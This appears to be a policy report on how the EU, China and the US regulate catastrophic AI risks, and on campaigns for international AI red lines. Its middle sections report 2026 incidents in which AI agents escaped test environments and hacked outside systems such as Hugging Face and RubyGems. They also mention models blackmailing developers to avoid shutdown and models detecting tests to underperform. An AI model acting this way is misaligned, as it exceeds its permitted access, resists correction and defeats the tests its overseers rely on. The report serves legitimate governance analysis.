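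So far the office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for the makers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall or fine had followed by late November.

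The spokesman was responding to a series of accidents during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two from the summer: an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies by guessing login details that it took to be part of the test.

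Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its independent scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

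Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such accidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act for an unreleased model in a test, even if the model breaks into somebody else's computers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

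The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires companies to address risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if the Act applied only after release. However, applying the duties to every unreleased model would leave the exemption with little effect, and the EU's courts have not yet decided between the two readings.

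The reporting duty has proved easier to apply. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an accident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. According to an open letter described by Uuk, a more basic weakness is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power companies use and how their models perform in tests.

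The EU AI Office would need more staff to check them. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the Act's main threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

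### China names the dangers in guidance

China's main document on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. It covers the risks that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, make cyberattacks easier, or escape human control. The first edition, from 2024, had already warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans, although China Briefing credits the 2025 edition with adding loss of control.

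The framework is not binding. It pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), discusses catastrophic risks and open-source models in more detail than the first edition did. The framework also recommends a national system for assessing AI safety, though the Carnegie Endowment notes that the science of measuring such risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

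In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, also signed voluntary commitments through an industry association to test their models for dangers and research the safety of advanced systems. The commitments set no common level of danger at which a company must stop.

No binding Chinese rule from 2026 appears to deal specifically with these catastrophic risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and relies on updates to the framework to keep its influence.

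The closest recent work concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists them among the subjects of China's 2026 rules. A Chinese report on future standards for agents focuses on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

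General cybersecurity law covers some of the consequences of AI-driven cyberattacks. Inside Privacy describes measures that took effect in November 2025 and clarify when operators of networks in China must report incidents. These measures would cover an attack on a Chinese power company whether or not AI carried it out.

China could use its safety assessment for public chatbots to keep dangerous ones off the market, but none of the 31 risks in the national standard specifically covers weapons knowledge, hacking or loss of control. A model could therefore fail for its answers about the Communist Party without anyone testing whether it can help make a virus. The CAC could add such tests without a new law, but they would not automatically cover models that companies use only internally.

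### What Washington asks of developers

The US federal government asks AI developers to cooperate but forbids them very little. Its main risk management framework is voluntary, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and so is the pre-release review offered under President Trump's June 2026 order. Federal agencies can test whether models can help with weapons or hacking if the companies agree. The order gives the government no power to block a release, even if the test results are alarming.

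However, the US government has used export controls to restrict access to AI models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

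For a time this worked much like a capability ban. But the order restricted access by foreigners, which is a poor substitute for a rule based on how dangerous a model is, since Americans can also commit terrorist attacks. The US government decided about one company's models without publishing a general standard. It also has no restrictions on open-source models, and its July 2025 AI plan encourages companies to release them.

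### The bans that California and New York gave up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from certain attacks or crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

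Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million. The law does not specify how dangerous a model must be before a company has to withhold it, so developers set that limit in their own plans, as they do under the European code. The largest developers must also regularly send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

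The reporting rules also have gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face hack might not have qualified. Schwab and colleagues cite research comparing SB 53 with the AI Act, which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses or groups of related incidents that are individually too small to report. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten test runs, the kind of pattern such rules can miss.

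New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety plans but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar law in Illinois takes effect on the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can tell the public whether a company followed its plan, a check that California does not require. None of the three laws appears to ban the release of a dangerous model outright.

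Legislators in two of these states did vote for such a ban. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that removed the ban but kept the duty to assess the danger. Negotiators of the Council of Europe's convention had also dropped a prohibition and kept a duty to assess.

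### Do the three systems fear the same things?

Documents from Europe, China and the United States largely support the common claim that all three worry about the same AI catastrophes, but not necessarily the claim that none of them bans the capabilities involved.

| Question | EU code of practice | China's Framework 2.0 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Help with CBRN attacks or accidents | Spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons knowledge | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon |
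| Cyberattacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | AI that makes attacks easier | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | Harmful manipulation on a large scale | Effects on public opinion and behaviour | Not named as a catastrophic risk |
| Is it binding? | The code is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding | No | Yes |
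| Who sets the limit for release? | The developer, under AI Office supervision | The framework sets no binding limit | The developer |

Agreement is strongest on weapons. It is weaker on loss of control because the American entry in the table comes from a state rather than the federal government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", whereas the European Commission lists loss of control among the dangers its rules address (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for human control of AI, but his government's most detailed warnings are in guidance that companies don't have to follow.

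No general rule bans these capabilities, but the EU can have a dangerous model withdrawn, and the United States has used export controls to restrict two models. Both act case by case, after a company has built the model. That may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

Governments' own interests also help explain which bans are possible. Governments have formally renounced biological weapons, so a ban on AI that helps make them would not deprive their armed forces of anything they openly seek. By contrast, American, Chinese and several European intelligence services hack foreign networks, and they would insist on an exemption from any ban on AI that can do the same. No government wants to lose control of its AI, but autonomous agents make this more likely, and many governments want to use them.

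### Would a capability ban work?

The most common objection is that dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that can explain how a virus evades the immune system can help design a vaccine, and one that finds software flaws can help the software's owners repair them. Anthropic has given Mythos to about 150 organisations in 15 countries for this purpose, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The European code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical abilities. A complete ban on either ability could leave defenders worse off, particularly if criminals obtained a similar model elsewhere.

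Supporters of a ban can reply that the law already restricts dangerous things while permitting their lawful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members make small amounts of nerve agents for research and protection, under strict limits and inspection. A similar rule for AI could allow vetted laboratories to use a model that the public may not. Anthropic has done something like this voluntarily by offering Fable with safeguards and restricting Mythos. This approach works well for models that a company hosts itself, but users can often remove the safeguards from an open-source model, so a ban might have to prohibit the open release of models with the most dangerous abilities.

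Loss of control poses a different problem because it does not depend on a single skill that could be banned. The code treats using tools, planning far ahead and automating AI research as possible sources of danger, but developers advertise all of these abilities. A ban on models copying themselves to other computers without permission would be easier to write and would affect few businesses. But it would not have prevented the accidents of 2026, in which models seem to have used ordinary hacking skills in places where they were not supposed to be.

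Nobody can yet reliably measure AI models' most dangerous abilities, which is perhaps the strongest objection to a ban. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a test of practical laboratory questions. This alarming result did not prove that a beginner could use the model to make a virus. Researchers can compare volunteers who have a model's help with volunteers who have only the internet, but they cannot ethically let them make a real pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results apply to real ones. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities if the testers do not know how to get its best performance, or if the model detects the test and performs below its ability.

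Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company could break a ban on building dangerous models before it knew its model was dangerous. A ban on release avoids this problem, and the EU has already written one for image generators that lack adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Such a ban would be harder to apply to models that could help someone make a pathogen. A regulator can recognize a forbidden image immediately, but somebody would have to follow a model's instructions for making a pathogen to confirm that they work.

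Uncertainty can also be an argument for caution. Drug makers have to show that a medicine is safe enough before regulators approve it, and a law could require the same of AI developers. The European code moves in this direction by making developers justify each decision to proceed. A stricter version would let the regulator set the limit and require its approval before release. That would delay many harmless models and give officials a great deal of power over a technology that most of them know less well than the developers do.

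Competition is the objection politicians raise most often. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. An American ban alone might therefore keep an ability from the public for less than a year. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its companies. Some developers say they would like to slow down together. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

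A delay of several months could still be worthwhile if software owners used it to fix flaws, or if laboratories used it to improve their checks on who orders DNA. Rivals also share an interest in keeping such abilities from terrorists, since an epidemic that began in one country would spread to the others. In 1969 President Nixon renounced American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought these weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, but few officials in Washington or Beijing would think that of advanced AI.

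## Attempts to agree on international red lines

Since 2024, scientists, companies and campaigners have tried to set international red lines for dangerous AI, meaning limits that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a short list at their first attempt, but governments have not agreed on one. There is also little in governments' own laws on the greatest dangers that an international agreement could copy.

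### Five red lines from Beijing

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of expert meetings. Those who signed the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

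- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

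Several of these red lines ban capabilities. A model that could carry out a cyberattack causing serious losses would cross the fourth line even if it never did so. But the scientists did not put a figure on "serious" losses, so it is hard to say whether the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had crossed that line.

To enforce the red lines, the signatories proposed that governments register the most powerful models and training runs, and that developers be required to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The signatories spoke only for themselves, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has adopted the plan.

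### What companies promised in Seoul

Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify levels of risk that the most advanced models must not exceed without effective safeguards. The United States signed this statement, but China, which took part in the summit, did not. Twenty companies also made voluntary commitments, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website by supporters of red lines.

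The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is nominally a red line, but each company decides where its line is and can later move it. The EU's code of practice has the same weakness, though a regulator reviews the company's choice.

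In September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, AI executives signed another accord, this time to "self-police" their work. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding", which suggests that courts can't enforce it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign for an agreement between governments is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

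More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories come from both sides of the US-China rivalry and include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who has advised the Chinese government on AI. Although no government has signed, more than 90 organisations have, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Chinese government helped to set up.

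The campaigners give examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on mass surveillance and a ban on developing AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. They do not endorse any particular red line, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, but it also means the signatories have agreed that there should be red lines without agreeing on what they should be.

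Campaigners sometimes overstate how much governments have already agreed. For example, they say the United States and China have accepted the principle of keeping AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions" about nuclear weapons, but the two countries' 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. According to the post on the OECD's website, the Council of Europe's convention includes a moratorium on AI incompatible with human rights, but the convention only requires governments to assess whether they need one.

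In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at each. The same campaign convened all the workshops, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably favour them already, which weakens the evidence of agreement.

One of these workshops took place in London on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups the participants' concerns into seven domains instead of six.

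| Subject | Beijing statement | Global Call's six domains | Athens Roundtable's seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, through the lines on self-copying, power and deception | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes, in one domain with children's safety |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes, in one domain with manipulation |
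| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes, together with military escalation |
| AI in control of critical infrastructure | No | Not a separate domain | Yes |
| Human rights and justice | No | No | Yes |

Some of the red lines discussed in London were much more specific than the Global Call's. Participants proposed banning AI systems that update themselves while running, and banning secret codes that models could use to coordinate with each other. They also proposed keeping models with "superhuman persuasion" off the market. The Future Society says these ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

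Participants also expected enforcement to be difficult. They thought any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because developers already use AI to improve AI. They predicted that governments and companies would seek national security exemptions and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention already contain national security exemptions.

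### Governments ask for tests, not bans

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in *HRC63* (2026), his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to unite "at a minimum" around "agreed red lines" and independent verification.

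Türk did not list the red lines, although in the same speech he supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. His choice of countries was shrewd because a fairly small group could have real influence over developers of advanced AI, who depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. But the group would have to include the United States and China, where most of those developers are based.

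Fifteen days later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts to assess the risks. They also suggested a new international body that would verify compliance and convene governments when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds. Crossing a threshold would not necessarily lead to a ban. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed that day.

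Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, together with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, contains promises to develop common tests, share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The companies also promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. This promise comes close to the Global Call's proposed ban on AI that people cannot switch off, but a company whose shutdown mechanism failed would not have broken a law. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

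Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may need a crisis. The summer's accidents were a small test of this view. They seem to have made governments act faster, since the September call mentions AI systems that had escaped tests and gained access to real-world systems. But the governments demanded testing and oversight and did not name anything they would forbid.

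### Where the deadline stands

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have endorsed an international list of AI red lines like the campaign's examples. The closest equivalent is still UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which rejects two practices but is not legally binding.

The campaigners had hoped that governments would endorse a few initial red lines at a summit in India in February, but the summit does not seem to have produced such a list. They had also hoped that countries in the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI, would promote the idea. When G7 leaders met in Évian in June, their texts did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The texts did call for a safer digital space for minors, which governments find much easier to agree on. The campaigners also wanted the UN's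 Global Dialogue in July to produce a set of red lines, but that meeting had no power to adopt any.

The campaign's call demands an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, but its plan sets an easier target for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them. Neither had appeared with less than four weeks left. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has in effect set a later date. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

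### What twenty jurisdictions already prohibit

An international agreement would be easier to write if many countries already had similar bans at home. Schwab and colleagues tested this in a study of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates.

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills for rules on general-purpose AI. They recorded what each rule forbade, whether it was binding, and whether it gave anyone a way to detect a breach. They often used an AI model to find and classify passages, but a researcher checked every one against the original. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

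The study's main limitation is that it excludes the two countries that build most of the leading models, and all rules on defence and national security. It also excludes ordinary criminal laws unless they specifically cover AI-made material or conduct, so a country with a strict law against biological weapons could still score zero on that topic. The researchers warn against generalising from the twenty countries because they did not choose them at random.

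Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, but their count includes non-binding guidance, bills that parliaments have not passed, and rules that only restrict a practice. Only 39 are absolute bans.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome, however it comes about. The UAE, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. Capability bans, the prohibitions most like the campaign's red lines on AI behaviour, are therefore uncommon and mostly voluntary.

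Only one prohibition deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive hacking. Loss of control does better, but nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on it are in documents from the UAE. Even where several places address it, they forbid different things:

- Emirati ethics guidance rules out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own.
- The Australian state of New South Wales wants limits on self-copying and a switch that can stop a system immediately.
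- India's guidelines require human approval before AI takes critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

No prohibition in the study states how capable a model must be before the ban applies, so negotiators could not propose a threshold from one country's law to the others. The nearest equivalents are the computing-power thresholds above which special safety duties apply in the EU and South Korea, and these differ by a factor of ten. A model between the two thresholds would normally count as a systemic risk in the EU but would not be covered in South Korea.

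### Who would notice a breach?

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% give no indication of who would notice a breach. Most of the others rely on the company or agency to monitor itself, or do not name a monitor. Based on the percentages Schwab and colleagues give, only about eight name an independent monitor, such as a police force or a certification body.

Absolute bans are less likely than other bans to have a way of detecting violations. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 have none, partly because many are in criminal laws, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters, which rely on violators' fear of embarrassment. Bans with conditions are more often part of a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

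This may matter less for criminal laws than the figure suggests. Laws against theft do not usually specify how the police will learn of a burglary, because the victim reports it. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself can also go to the police. But nobody is likely to report that a model could help make a pathogen until someone has tried to use it that way, so a ban on that capability would be nearly useless without regular tests.

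### How the choice of domains changes the picture

The Global Call's six domains cover 43% of the 127 prohibitions, while the Athens Roundtable's seven cover 54%. Most of this difference of roughly 14 prohibitions comes from human rights and justice, a domain only on the Athens list. Autonomous weapons are on both lists but do not affect either figure, because the study excluded military rules.

Fifteen of the prohibitions concern human rights and justice, and twelve of these are about surveillance. Nine of the twelve fall outside the Global Call's domains, and eight of the nine come from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. These eight include bans on scraping faces for recognition databases, inferring people's political opinions from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police. According to Schwab and colleagues, they form the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study.

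The campaigners give surveillance as one of their examples, but it is not among the six domains on their list. They built the list from the subjects that came up at every workshop, which tends to exclude anything that some participants would rather not discuss. Leaving out surveillance may also make the list easier to accept for China and for European interior ministers who want more facial recognition. But an agreement on the six domains would leave out much of what Europe has banned.

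Negotiators would find many national laws on manipulation and children's safety, but hardly any on weapons of mass destruction and none on hacking, whichever list they choose. The study therefore undermines the campaign's claim that governments already have laws to build on, at least for the gravest dangers. One of its authors works for The Future Society, which helps run the campaign, so the result is unlikely to stem from hostility to red lines.

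### Bans first or checks first?

Campaigners want governments to start with prohibitions. holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, as arguing at the call's launch that nations that cannot agree on what to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". On this view, red lines are the easiest thing for rival governments to accept, because none of them gains from a pandemic or from losing control of its own AI. A common limit would also stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules.

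The campaigners cite treaties that rivals negotiated during the Cold War, but some of their precedents are weak. The chemical weapons ban has worked well, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons. The campaigners also cite the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as an important global norm. That declaration is not binding, and the General Assembly adopted it by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States voted for it, while China and Britain voted against.

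Critics object that a vague or unverifiable red line can do more harm than none. Cautious companies might give up useful research to stay well clear of the line, while reckless ones would claim to have complied. Governments could also cite the agreement as proof that they had dealt with the danger. If nobody can check compliance, each country will suspect its rivals of cheating and may decide to cheat first.

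Supporters concede much of this. The post on the OECD's website says that red lines need precise definitions, and its example shows how hard these are to write. It suggests defining prohibited power-seeking as an action that gives an AI system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which an AI office assistant might do by installing a useful program. A ban on self-copying is easier to define because an observer can see whether a copy exists.

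The same post proposes that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will not cross a line, as nuclear power plant operators must prove that an accident is extremely unlikely. It acknowledges that the developers of many current chatbots probably could not do so. If governments took the requirement literally, they might have to withdraw most of the AI models people use today, a drastic measure compared with the modest common minimum that campaigners describe.

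Demanding too much precision is also risky. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable feared that companies would insist on measurable proof of harm before anyone acted, and that slow psychological damage would never meet that standard. Verification is also more promising than critics sometimes suggest. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test some models before release, though only with the developers' permission and often for just a few days.

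Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can act before settling this dispute. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can force a company to respond to what it finds. A parliament could give its own institute that power without waiting for a treaty. It could also create a way to detect breaches of a ban it already has. Dubai's financial centre did this in 2026 by creating a certification scheme to check compliance with its 2023 rules.

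This seems the most practical of the proposals, and it would give later negotiators something tested to copy. But it would not close the largest gap. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues cite, doubts that countries without a leading AI developer can restrain one through regulation, and thinks they should focus on how people use AI. A Kenyan regulator with new powers might keep a dangerous model off the Kenyan market, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from building one.
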